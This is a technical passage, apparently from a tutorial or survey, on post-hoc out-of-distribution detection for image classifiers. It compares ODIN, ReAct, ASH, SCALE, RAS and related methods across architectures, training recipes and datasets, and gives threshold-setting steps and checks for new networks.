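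On CIFAR-100, the rule beats tuning on the matching OOD images for two of the three sets. This should almost never happen when both methods use the same network and candidates, so the networks or the searches must have differed. The original ODIN paper reports 44.3% and 44.0% for those two sets with the same architecture, about 14 points better than the last column. The CIFAR-10 gaps of 37 to 41 points are too large to be explained by such differences.

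Hsu and colleagues also chose ε on the same ID images that they used to measure detection. This probably makes little difference, because they tried only six values. Their best results come from a classifier with two output branches that has to be trained from the start, so they don't show how well detection would work on a pretrained network.

### Keeping the original predictions

Users normally want the detector to leave the classifier's predictions unchanged, but clipping and pruning can change the predicted class, as the drop in ID accuracy with ReAct showed.

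Classifying with the original activations avoids this and adds little computation, because only the final layer runs twice. On a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the second run takes about two million multiplications, compared with about four billion for the whole network. ODIN and PRO get the original prediction from their first forward pass. Zhang and colleagues list the same ID accuracy for every post-hoc method, as expected when the original activations are used for classification.

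With SCALE, only the biases can change the predicted class, because the final layer adds them after the scaling:

$$z_k = e^{r}\,(w_k \cdot h) + b_k$$

Suppose the weighted sums for two classes are 2.0 and 1.9 and their biases are 0 and 0.3. The original logits are 2.0 and 2.2, so the second class wins. Scaling the activations by 5 changes the logits to 10.0 and 9.8, so the first class wins. Scaling reduces the relative effect of the biases, so it is guaranteed to preserve the order of the classes only if all the biases are equal. The order of two classes can change only if their weighted sums are closer together than their biases, so scaling should mostly affect inputs that were nearly tied.

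Methods that change the activations more drastically can also have little effect on accuracy. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that RAS, which replaces every activation value, changed accuracy from 76.17% to 76.04% on the ResNet-50 and from 95.06% to 95.03% on CIFAR-10. The largest drop among the eight networks tested was 0.21 points, on ImageNet-200. Keeping the original predictions is still safer, because accuracy can stay level while some correct predictions become wrong and some wrong ones become correct.

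At *T* = 1,000, ODIN's scores are all close to one divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, images with average logit gaps of 5 and 15 score about 0.1005 and 0.1014. With 1,000 classes, they score about 0.001005 and 0.001015. A system that also reports confidence should compute it separately at an ordinary temperature.

The narrow range can also cause rounding problems. Many networks run in 16-bit arithmetic, which can represent only about 15 different values between 0.1005 and 0.1014, so many images would get the same score. If ε is zero, the top logit minus the mean logit gives nearly the same ranking without this problem.

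### Computation, memory and data

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many passes each image makes through the network. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass computes the gradient. When only the gradient with respect to the image is needed, a backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Stored in advance | ID data needed, apart from the threshold | Settings |
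|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 2 | 1 | nothing | none | *T*, ε |
| ODIN with ε = 0 | 1 | 0 | nothing | none | *T* |
| PRO with *K* steps | *K* + 1 | *K* | nothing | none | ε, *K* |
| ReAct | 1 | 0 | one limit | activations, to set the limit | *p* |
| ASH | 1 | 0 | nothing | none | *p* |
| SCALE | 1 | 0 | nothing | none | *p* |
| RAS | 1 | 0 | one value per unit | activations, to build the profile | none |

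ODIN therefore takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary prediction, and PRO with seven steps takes about fifteen times as much. PRO's steps also have to run one after another. As written, Chen and colleagues' algorithm computes one more gradient after the last score, but a program can skip it.

Backward passes also need more memory, because the layers' intermediate results have to stay in memory until the gradient is computed. Some systems run networks in a form that cannot compute gradients, so they cannot use PRO and can use ODIN only with ε = 0.

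ReAct and RAS need ID data only once, without labels, and store very little afterwards. RAS keeps 2,048 numbers for a ResNet-50. Guglielmo and Masana found that RAS improved on the energy score even with a profile built from a few images, and that held-out images worked nearly as well as training images. This helps someone who has downloaded a network without its training data. Methods that compare each input with stored training examples need far more space. Storing the activations of a tenth of ImageNet's training images takes about a gigabyte.

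Zhang and colleagues timed the methods in OpenOOD on batches of 200 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 and one graphics card. MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct added little time to the ordinary forward pass, but they list ASH among the methods that could take orders of magnitude longer. That is surprising for such a simple change to one activation vector, and the implementation may be responsible, so it makes sense to time one's own code before ruling ASH out.

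### Combining methods

ReAct and ODIN act at different points in the computation, so one can use both. Sun and colleagues tested clipping with three scores, and the table gives the average FPR95 before and after.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.71 → 53.81 | 80.72 → 75.45 | 66.95 → 58.28 |
| Energy | 35.60 → 32.91 | 71.93 → 59.61 | 58.41 → 31.43 |
| ODIN | 31.10 → 28.81 | 66.21 → 59.91 | 56.48 → 44.10 |

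Clipping lowers the average FPR95 in all nine cases, but by very different amounts. On ImageNet, ODIN is about two points better than energy before clipping and almost 13 points worse after it. If ODIN's two-point lead and ReAct's 27-point gain with energy added up, ODIN with ReAct would have an FPR95 of about 29.5%, far below the actual 44.10%. On CIFAR-10, the same sum gives 28.4%, close to the actual 28.81%.

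Energy probably gained the most from clipping on ImageNet because it also depends on the overall level of the logits, while MSP and ODIN use only the differences between them. Suppose clipping lowers an OOD image's logits from (9, 5, 5, 5) to (6, 2, 2, 2). The energy score falls from 9.05 to 6.05, but MSP stays the same at any temperature because the differences have not changed. Clipping a real network changes both the level and the differences, so this explanation assumes that most of the improvement on ImageNet comes from the lower level.

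ODIN's perturbation may lose some of its effect too. A clipped activation stays at the limit *c* when the image changes slightly, so its slope is zero. If the program computes ODIN's gradient after clipping, the most active units no longer influence the direction of the step. Two methods can also correct the same mistakes, and using both doesn't help with those images.

Some losses don't show in the averages. On cropped LSUN, clipping made MSP, ODIN and energy perform worse on both CIFAR networks. ODIN's FPR95 there rose from 7.81% to 14.99% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.72% to 36.61% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, clipping lowered ODIN's FPR95 with the CIFAR-100 network from 40.94% to 22.87%.

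The best combination also depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10, ODIN with ReAct has the lowest FPR95, but energy with ReAct has a slightly higher AUROC (94.27% against 94.04%) and needs no gradient. The ranking of base scores can also change once the activations are modified. On ImageNet, GEN had a higher AUROC than energy before RAS was applied (84.60% against 84.03%) and a lower one afterwards (85.89% against 86.55%). Testing complete combinations is therefore better than picking the best base score first and then adding the best modification.

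### Setting a percentile and a threshold

The following example sets up ReAct with the energy score on a ResNet-50, using 5,000 held-out in-distribution images. These images should get the same resizing and cropping as the images the detector will score in deployment.

1. Split the images at random into two halves, so that the threshold does not depend on the images that set the limit.
2. Run the first half through the network and pool the activations. With 2,048 units, that makes about 5.1 million values.
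3. Start from a published percentile, here *p* = 90, and set *c* to the value that 90% of the pooled activations fall below.
4. Clip the activations of the second half at *c*, compute the energy scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
5. To accept 95%, reject the lowest 125 of the 2,500 images. The threshold λ is the 126th lowest score.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with *p* = 85 and *p* = 95, and note the ID accuracy with clipped activations each time.
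7. If any plausible OOD images are available, compare the three settings on them. Several different kinds are better than many images of one kind, and some should stay unused for a final check.

ID data is enough to set the threshold, but not to find the percentile that detects OOD images best. Without OOD images, it is sensible to use the published value unless the checks below give a reason to change it. ASH and SCALE don't need step 2 because they compute the percentile separately for each image. ODIN uses a temperature and step size instead of *p*. Changing any setting also changes the scale of the scores, so the threshold has to be set again.

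The threshold is only an estimate. With 2,500 images, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between about 4% and 6%, but with 200 it could easily be 2% or 8%.

Accepting 95% of ID images is also a convention. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector has ReAct's FPR95 of 31.43%. It flags about 69 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only about one in eight flagged inputs is OOD. If a person has to check every flag, a lower threshold may be better.

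False alarms do less harm on images the classifier would have misclassified. Liang and colleagues set ODIN's threshold to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 images. Their DenseNet classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images correctly, but only around 82% of the rejected ones.

Several signs suggest that a setting is wrong:

- ID accuracy with the modified activations drops by more than a point or two. Keeping the original predictions hides this drop, so it needs a separate check.
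- The limit *c* is zero. This happens when more than *p*% of the activations are zero, and clipping then gives every image the same score.
- On new ID images, the share of clipped activations is far from 10%, or the false-alarm rate is far from 5%. The images may have changed, or their preparation may differ.
- The best value is at the end of the list of candidates. A better one may lie beyond it.
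- Different kinds of OOD images favor very different values, as with ODIN's near-OOD and far-OOD settings. No single value will then suit all of them.
- ODIN's perturbation changes the predicted class of many ID images. The step is too large for the first-order argument behind it to hold.

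## Checking the method against the network's architecture and training

Some methods fail on some networks no matter how carefully one tunes them. The two network properties that matter most are the architecture, which determines whether the penultimate-layer activations can be negative, and the training recipe, which affects how large the activations and logits become. Most results in the previous sections come from ResNets with rectified activations and standard training, so they may not hold for newer networks.

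### What negative activations do to scaling and pruning

SCALE and ASH-S multiply activations by $e^r$, where *r* is the total activation *Q* divided by the part $Q_p$ above a percentile. If no activation is negative, *r* is at least 1, so the activations always grow. This is not guaranteed when some activations are negative, because they reduce *Q* but usually fall below the percentile and so aren't included in $Q_p$.

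Suppose an ID input to the toy network produces the activations (2.0, 1.6, −2.5, −2.9), and SCALE counts the top half. The total is −1.8 and the top half sums to 3.6, so *r* = −0.5 and the factor is about 0.61. SCALE therefore shrinks the activations, and the energy score falls from 3.61 to 2.25. An OOD input with activations (1.5, 1.3, 0.2, 0.1) has an *r* of about 1.11, so its score rises from 3.10 to 8.49. Scaling thus reverses the energy score's correct ranking of the two inputs.

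The ratio also stops measuring how evenly the activation is spread, which is why Kim and colleagues compute it from absolute values.

Layer normalisation, which ViTs and ConvNeXt apply shortly before the final linear layer, can make *r* almost meaningless. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Without the learned scale and shift, the entries would always sum to zero, so *r* would be 0 for every input and SCALE would be identical to the energy score. With them, *r* varies, but its variation has little to do with how evenly the activation is spread.

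Pruning causes a separate problem in networks with negative activations. In a ResNet, ASH removes the activations closest to zero. In a network with negative activations, it also removes the most negative ones, which can be as large in magnitude as those it keeps. Pruning the ID input above to (2.0, 1.6, 0, 0) removes the evidence against classes B and C. The logit for B rises from −5.4 to 0, the logit for C rises from −0.9 to 1.6, and MSP drops from 0.99 to 0.86. In a trained network, pruning also removes evidence for a class, because a negative activation with a negative weight raises that class's logit.

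These problems affect many current networks. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and only two, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, have rectified penultimate activations.

### How the methods compare across architectures

Guglielmo and Masana tested the main activation methods on five ImageNet networks, using the energy score and the OpenOOD datasets. The table gives average AUROC in percent. Only the ResNet-50 has rectified activations.

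| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.03 | 76.76 | 69.36 | 59.36 | 72.35 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 84.27 | 77.87 | 80.85 | 79.12 |
| ASH-P | 85.44 | 63.24 | 31.68 | 16.89 | 22.32 |
| ASH-S | 89.68 | 56.18 | 32.59 | 26.86 | 22.68 |
| SCALE | 90.42 | 59.05 | 60.10 | 65.22 | 68.64 |
| RAS | 86.55 | 83.78 | 83.31 | 84.86 | 81.48 |
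| AdaSCALE-A | 91.62 | 84.62 | 84.32 | 85.79 | 82.43 |

SCALE is almost four points better than RAS on ResNet-50 but almost 13 points worse on ViT-B/16. ASH-S falls to 22.68% on ViT-B/16, far below chance, so OOD images usually score higher than ID images. Poor tuning probably isn't the cause, because Guglielmo and Masana report each competing method at its best setting.

They attribute the failures of ASH and SCALE to negative activations and emphasise the ratio *r*. For ASH, pruning looks like the larger problem, because ASH-P doesn't use *r* yet does as badly as ASH-S on ViT-B/16 and worse on ConvNeXt-B. SCALE, which uses *r* without pruning, is only four points below energy on ViT-B/16 and six points above it on ConvNeXt-B.

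SCALE loses the most on EfficientNet-B0, where it scores almost 18 points below energy. That network ends with the SiLU function, which never goes below about −0.28, so its negative activations are all small. They can still add up across 1,280 units, but the loss is large enough to suggest that something else about this network also makes scaling unsuitable. Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence against *r* on Swin-B, where they raised SCALE's AUROC by 14 points just by computing the ratio from absolute values.

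Clipping does not require rectified activations. The operation min(*h*, *c*) leaves negative values unchanged, and ReAct outperforms the energy score on all five networks. The gain ranges from 3 points on the ResNet-50 to 21 points on ConvNeXt-B, where ReAct may have more room to improve the score because energy does so badly.

RAS has the most consistent results, between 81% and 87% on all five networks. Guglielmo and Masana, who had an interest in this outcome, write that RAS outperforms every compared method in all scenarios except the ImageNet ResNet-50. This is true for FPR95 but slightly too favorable for AUROC, where ReAct also beats RAS by half a point on EfficientNet-B0 and ASH-S beats it by one point on ImageNet-200.

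They list AdaSCALE separately because it needs an extra backward pass. It has a higher AUROC than RAS on all five networks, but RAS has a lower FPR95 on the four with negative activations. The results also help resolve Regmi's disagreement with Kim and colleagues over AdaSCALE. A third group, which has a competing method, finds AdaSCALE-A ahead of SCALE by 1.2 points on the ResNet-50. AdaSCALE-A's large advantage over SCALE on the other four networks supports Regmi's claim that it works across architectures.

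In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared 16 existing methods on three convolutional networks and two transformers. ASH fell to near chance on ViT-B/16. They attribute this to layer normalisation, which leaves the activation spread over all units, whereas ASH assumes that a few units carry most of it.

In their plots, OOD images produced isolated spikes above ReAct's limit in a convolutional network, but the ViT's activations were symmetric, with no clear difference between ID and OOD images. Yet ReAct gained almost seven points on ViT-B/16 in Guglielmo and Masana's test. The two ViTs may have had different weights, or clipping may help by making the scores less variable, as Zhu and colleagues argued, rather than by removing OOD spikes.

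The energy score can perform about as well on a transformer as on a convolutional network. Yang, Kim and Bahk report an AUROC of 79.3% on ViT-B/16 and 84.0% on Swin-B, compared with 82.0% on a ResNet-50. Their method, CORE, adds a second score to the energy. To compute this score, CORE takes the part of the activation vector perpendicular to the predicted class's weights and measures how closely its direction matches the average for that class in the training data. Over the five setups, CORE averaged 84.9%, compared with 80.6% for energy alone. It needs labelled training images, but about 13 per class are enough.

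Activation patterns also seem to depend more on the network than on the dataset. As described earlier, OOD images had stronger top activations than ID images in the ImageNet ResNet-50, but weaker ones in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Guglielmo and Masana found that OOD images also had weaker top activations in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet, so the images alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

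None of these comparisons isolates the effect of architecture. The energy score neither prunes activations nor uses *r*, yet its AUROC is 25 points lower on ConvNeXt-B than on the ResNet-50. Published weights for newer architectures usually also come from newer training recipes, so training may explain some of the difference.

### The same architecture with 56 training recipes

To isolate the effect of training, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, kept the architecture and the data fixed. They collected 56 ResNet-50s, all trained only on ImageNet, and tested 21 post-hoc methods on each. The networks include:

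- one with the original training recipe
- 15 with adversarial training
- 22 with various kinds of image augmentation
- 7 that first learned general features by comparing images with one another
- 10 with modern recipes that combine several improvements
- one with frozen random filters

Of the eight OOD sets, two are near-OOD, three are far-OOD, two are "extreme" (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing), and one contains synthetic images.

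They retuned each method's settings for every network, so percentiles that suit only standard training can't fully explain the results. ODIN was at a small disadvantage because neither of its two candidate step sizes was zero, the value chosen in earlier ImageNet tests.

Krumpl and colleagues found that OOD detection improved with classifier accuracy up to about the level of the original training recipe and then declined, although many researchers expect more accurate classifiers to be better at it. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists each network's average AUROC over all methods and OOD sets, and the table shows a selection in percent.

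| Training | ID accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strongest | 54.55 | 70.62 |
| Adversarial, moderate | 73.22 | 87.50 |
| Original recipe | 76.19 | 89.07 |
| timm A3 | 77.45 | 79.07 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.54 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| timm A1 | 80.14 | 84.65 |
| timm A1h | 80.15 | 75.69 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 |

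Here timm and torchvision are widely used libraries of image models, and the names after them refer to particular recipes.

Detection rose with accuracy mostly because stronger adversarial training lowered both, so the trend doesn't show that making an ordinary classifier more accurate would improve its detection.

Detection tends to get worse as accuracy rises, but the training recipe is a much better guide to detection than accuracy is. All nine networks with an accuracy above 79% had a lower average AUROC than the network trained with the original recipe. But AutoAugment and AugMix, which alter the training images without mixing their labels, raised accuracy by more than a point and slightly improved detection. Four networks with accuracies between 77.4% and 77.7% have AUROCs ranging from 79% to 90%. The timm A1 and A1h networks have almost identical accuracy, yet their AUROCs differ by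 nine points.

One might still expect higher accuracy to help, because a detector may give low scores to ID images that the classifier gets wrong, and a better classifier gets fewer wrong. This effect is large for MSP. Averaged over the networks, its AUROC was 90.72% with correctly classified ID images and 67.70% with misclassified ones. The gap was smaller for methods that rely less on the classifier's confidence. For KNN, which scores an image by its distance to the nearest training images in activation space, the figures were 89.13% and 83.96%.

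### How much depends on the match between method and network

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the differences in AUROC among their possible sources.

| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22 |
| Interaction of network and method | 21.05 |
| Network | 9.69 |
| Method | 7.08 |
| Interaction of method and OOD category | 5.30 |
| Interaction of network and OOD category | 3.39 |
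| Interaction of all three | 8.66 |
| Remainder | 10.62 |

The OOD category matters most because near-OOD images are hard for every method. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. If SCALE beat KNN by five points on every network, that would be an effect of the method. If it won by ten points on half the networks and lost by ten on the other half, the method would have no average effect, and all of the difference would come from the interaction between method and network.

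The interaction of network and method accounts for three times as much variance as the method alone. A ranking of methods on one network is therefore a fairly weak guide to their ranking on another. The interaction covers 1,176 combinations and so picks up more random variation, but the reported test statistic implies that chance would account for only about 2.5 of its 21 percentage points. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which most methods struggle, the interaction's share rose to about a third.

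The exact percentages depend on which networks are included. The strongest adversarial training produced classifiers with about 55% accuracy, which few people would deploy. A set of more typical networks could give a smaller interaction.

### Methods that do best with standard training

SCALE had the best average rank of the 21 methods, at 5.15, followed by GRAM at 6.54. A middling method would have an average rank of 11. ASH and fDBD also ranked near the top.

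GRAM computes the correlations between channels at many layers and compares them with the range seen on in-distribution data. fDBD measures how far an input's penultimate-layer activations are from the boundaries where the predicted class would change, relative to how far those activations are from the training average.

SCALE's results varied a lot around its average. SCALE, ASH and ReAct had their best or nearly best results on the network trained with the original recipe, and Krumpl and colleagues found a wide range of results on the others. GRAM's average AUROC over all the networks was only 1.74 points lower than its result with the original recipe, and fDBD's was 2.17 points lower. The confidence intervals for the average ranks suggest that SCALE's rank typically varied by about four places between networks, and GRAM's by less than three.

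Krumpl and colleagues call methods such as SCALE and ReAct specialists, and suggest that they suit standard training because researchers developed and tested them on networks trained that way. This is plausible, since nearly all the ImageNet results in the original ReAct, ASH and SCALE papers come from such networks. SCALE remains one of the best options for a ResNet-50 with standard training. When a network's training recipe is unknown, SCALE's average result is high, but there is a real risk that it will perform badly.

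### Why mixing images and smoothing labels hurts detection

The training recipes that most damage post-hoc scoring change the labels as well as the images. MixUp blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and weights the two labels by area. Label smoothing takes a small part of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses all three.

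In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) trained a series of ResNet-18s on ImageNet-200, adding techniques to a standard training recipe one at a time to find which ones harmed detection. Label smoothing and MixUp each lowered the AUROC of the maximum logit considerably. MixUp, for example, lowered it from 87.00% to 84.00% while raising accuracy from 86.37% to 86.87%. Changes that did not alter the labels, such as erasing random parts of an image, changing its colors or training for longer, had little effect.

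In each training step, the gradient of the loss moves the correct class's logit in proportion to its target probability minus its current probability. Suppose the current probability is 0.95. With an ordinary label the target is 1, so training still pushes the logit up, in proportion to 0.05. Label smoothing with a strength of 0.1 lowers the target to about 0.90, so training pushes the logit down by about the same amount. With ordinary labels, a larger lead for the top logit always lowers the loss, whereas with this smoothing and 1,000 classes, the loss is lowest when the top logit leads the others by about 9.1.

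Reducing logits harms detection when ID logits fall by a larger proportion than OOD logits. Halving every logit would leave the order of the maximum logits unchanged. But suppose an ID image has a maximum logit of 10 and an OOD image has one of 8. If the first falls by 40% and the second by 20%, they become 6.0 and 6.4, so the OOD image now has the higher maximum logit. Xiong and colleagues measured a larger proportional fall for ID images with both label smoothing and MixUp. This makes sense because training pushes down the logits of ID images directly and affects OOD images only indirectly.

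The training recipe also changes the activations. Krumpl and colleagues compared four of their ResNet-50s and found that the activation vectors became shorter and less varied from the original recipe to MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. The share of activations close to zero was more than a hundred times higher with TorchVision 2 than with the original recipe.

The next table shows how this affected detection, with iNaturalist as the OOD set. The values are FPR95 in percent. OOD is the positive class, as in OpenOOD v1.5, whose code they used.

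| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

Krumpl and colleagues conclude that ReAct becomes less effective because the activation pattern it depends on changes. The table supports this only for TorchVision 2, where ReAct is 11 points worse than the maximum logit. ReAct is still 17 points better with MixUp and 12 points better with CutMix, close to its 14-point advantage with the original recipe. On those two networks, clipping seems to help about as much as it does with the original recipe, and ReAct gets worse mainly because the logits become less useful for detecting OOD inputs. This comparison covers only one OOD set and is inexact because ReAct normally uses the energy score rather than the maximum logit.

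### Repairing the final layer: AugDelete

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, changing the training recipe changed KNN's AUROC by no more than about one point. KNN uses only the activations, so most of the damage must arise in the final layer, which turns them into logits. Their fix, AugDelete, therefore retrains only that layer.

1. Run labelled training images through the network once and store their penultimate activations.
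2. Keep all the earlier layers fixed.
3. Train the final layer's weights and biases on the stored activations, using ordinary labels without smoothing or mixing.
4. Compute the base score from the new logits.

This repair changes trained weights, so it is not strictly post-hoc, although Xiong and colleagues call it that. It still takes far less computation than retraining the network, because it needs no gradients for the earlier layers. Using 10% of the training images gave a large improvement, and using more than 20% to 30% gave almost no further gain.

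The next table compares torchvision's two versions of ResNet-50 weights, the newer of which was trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training images.

| Score | Older weights | Newer weights | Newer weights with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 83.02 / 53.02 | 72.84 / 84.75 | 83.08 / 63.11 |
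| ASH | 83.97 / 49.62 | 53.53 / 90.59 | 81.70 / 65.11 |
| KNN | 80.64 / 52.50 | 79.91 / 55.09 | 79.91 / 55.09 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 / 44.81 | 65.77 / 72.07 | 77.54 / 58.22 |
| ID accuracy | 76.18 | 80.92 | 80.31 |

The newer weights make the classifier almost five points more accurate but lower the maximum logit's AUROC by ten points. ASH falls almost to chance even though the architecture is the same and the activations are rectified, so checking the sign of the activations is not enough to tell whether the method will work.

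AugDelete brings the maximum logit's AUROC back to the level of the older weights and lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points. The maximum logit's FPR95 is still ten points higher than with the older weights, so Xiong and colleagues' description of detection with logit-based scores as comparable fits its AUROC but not its FPR95. ASH improves by 28 points but remains slightly worse than the plain maximum logit, so there is little reason to use it on the repaired network. AugDelete can't change KNN's results, because KNN does not use the final layer.

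Some damage remains in the earlier layers. On ImageNet-200, the newer recipe lowered the maximum logit's AUROC from 87.00% to 82.78%, and AugDelete raised it to 85.57%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. A user who wants to keep the original predictions can classify with the old final layer and use the new one only to compute the detection score.

A network can have both high accuracy and good detection if it is trained the right way. Xiong and colleagues also designed AugRevise, a training method that teaches the network to give mixed images lower scores than ordinary ones. On ImageNet-200, it raised accuracy from 86.37% to 87.67% and AUROC from 87.00% to 87.88%. However, it requires training the whole network from scratch.

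### Transformers again

Krumpl and colleagues repeated part of their study with four ViT-B/16 networks, each trained only on ImageNet with a different recipe. These networks were more accurate than the ResNet-50s but no better at detecting OOD images. Methods that change the activations did much worse on them, while KNN and GRAM still performed fairly well. Krumpl and colleagues connect this with a suggestion in OpenOOD v1.5 that researchers have unintentionally tuned post-hoc methods to convolutional networks.

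Four networks are too few to separate the effects of architecture and training, and the result for KNN conflicts with other evidence. Yang, Kim and Bahk report that KNN's AUROC was only 44.8% on ViT-B/16 but 83.6% on Swin-B. They suggest that in a high-dimensional space, a few training images can become the nearest neighbours of very many inputs, which makes OOD images look in-distribution. The two groups may have used different ViT weights, but either way, distance-based methods are not a safe default for transformers.

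AugDelete also improved detection on Swin-T and torchvision's ViT-B/16 without changing their architecture, so at least part of the poor detection on these transformers comes from how their final layers were trained. The energy score's low AUROC on ConvNeXt-B could have a similar cause, but confirming this would require a test on that network.

### Checks for a new network

The first three checks below need only ID images and take a few minutes. A few hundred images are enough for a first look.

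1. **Signs of the activations.** Record the vector that enters the final linear layer, after any normalisation, and count the negative values. If there are none, the basic requirement of ASH and SCALE holds. If there are many, avoid ASH, and use SCALE only with a corrected ratio. ReAct and RAS both work with negative values.
2. **The distribution of *r*.** Compute *r* for each image at the intended percentile. With rectified activations and the 85th percentile, every value must lie between 1 and about 6.7, so anything else points to a mistake in the code or the wrong layer. With negative activations, look for values below 1 and for extreme values, which occur when $Q_p$ is close to zero. If *r* is nearly the same for every image, SCALE will rank them much as the energy score does.
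3. **The effect of pruning.** For ASH, compare the predicted class's logit before and after pruning. If it changes a lot on ID images, the small or negative activations carry real evidence.
4. **The training recipe.** Look for MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing in the documentation. For torchvision models, the version number of the weights gives a strong hint. If several sets of weights are available, the most accurate one may not be the best for detection.
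5. **A comparison with the plain energy score.** Test both on several kinds of plausible OOD images, and include MSP, since energy itself does badly on some networks. If the more elaborate method wins on one kind and loses on another, its average gain may depend on the mix of images.

If the documentation doesn't describe the training recipe, the network's calibration error, the average gap between how confident its predictions are and how often they are right, can indicate whether the recipe hurts out-of-distribution detection. In the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, five of the 56 networks had an error above 18%, including those trained with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. All five had average AUROCs between 5 and 15 points lower than with the original recipe. A small error is less informative, because the timm D network had an error of only 2.97% and its average AUROC was still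 almost six points lower.

If the training recipe is the problem and labelled training images are available, it makes sense to try AugDelete before comparing activation methods, because AugDelete can change which of those methods help.

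## Checking the method on different datasets and kinds of unfamiliar input

A method that suits the network can still work well on some kinds of data and badly on others. Published averages often hide this, because they pool very different OOD sets and often come from a single ID dataset.

### Rankings on four ID datasets

The main OpenOOD tests use different ID datasets. The next table gives average FPR95, in percent, from *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. OOD is the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when 95% of OOD images are detected.

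| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.21 | 57.40 | 43.19 | 57.14 |
| Energy | 48.24 | 56.26 | 45.01 | 50.46 |
| ODIN | 63.81 | 58.54 | 47.24 | 55.38 |
| ReAct | 51.12 | 54.93 | 42.10 | 42.46 |
| ASH-S | 77.47 | 54.29 | 38.15 | 35.05 |
| SCALE | 71.77 | 54.60 | 38.89 | 34.02 |
| RAS | 40.16 | 52.31 | 36.70 | 40.92 |
| KNN | 27.52 | 56.17 | 40.43 | 48.83 |

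SCALE ranks first in the table on ImageNet but second worst on CIFAR-10. MSP ranks second on CIFAR-10 and last on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no method that won on all four datasets. They blame this partly on inconsistent testing, since researchers have developed their methods on different data.

The columns differ in network as well as dataset, since the first three use ResNet-18s and the last uses a ResNet-50. The network can matter, as SCALE did improve detection on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet. Results on the same dataset with a different network are therefore only a rough guide.

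Retraining the same network also changes the results. On CIFAR-10, SCALE's FPR95 on a single OOD set had an average standard deviation of 8.5 points over three training runs. This variation is too small to explain the 24-point gap between SCALE and energy. On CIFAR-100, the gap is 1.7 points and the standard deviation is about 2 points, so the two methods are practically tied.

### Near-OOD inputs

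The cleanest near-OOD test takes the known and unknown classes from the same dataset, so the images differ only in class. Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD data. The table shows FPR95 for MSP and then ODIN, with ID as the positive class.

| Network | The other 20 CIFAR-100 classes | TinyImageNet, cropped |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.1 → 81.1 | 72.9 → 22.7 |
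| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 80.4 → 78.3 | 71.3 → 46.7 |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 82.4 → 78.4 | 68.3 → 34.3 |

With the DenseNet, ODIN removes more than two-thirds of the errors on cropped TinyImageNet but hardly any on the unknown CIFAR-100 classes, although Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each.

A small experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. In a two-dimensional plot of the penultimate activations, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations are from the nearest class average relative to the normal spread, reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. Clipping or scaling can't do much to separate two groups whose activations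 are nearly the same.

The activation methods show a similar pattern. The next table gives the change in AUROC points relative to the energy score, first for near-OOD data and then for far-OOD data. It averages the results for each OOD set in *Ranked Activation Shift*, and the ODIN and ReAct averages agree with those in OpenOOD v1.5.

| ID data | ODIN | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
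| CIFAR-10 | −4.7 / −3.3 | −0.5 / −0.8 | −7.2 / −7.0 | −5.0 / −4.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.0 / −0.5 | −0.1 / +0.6 | −0.1 / +2.1 | 0.0 / +1.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | −2.2 / +0.9 | −0.6 / +1.4 | +2.2 / +3.6 | +2.3 / +3.1 |
| ImageNet | −1.1 / 0.0 | +1.5 / +4.2 | +3.6 / +7.0 | +5.4 / +7.1 |

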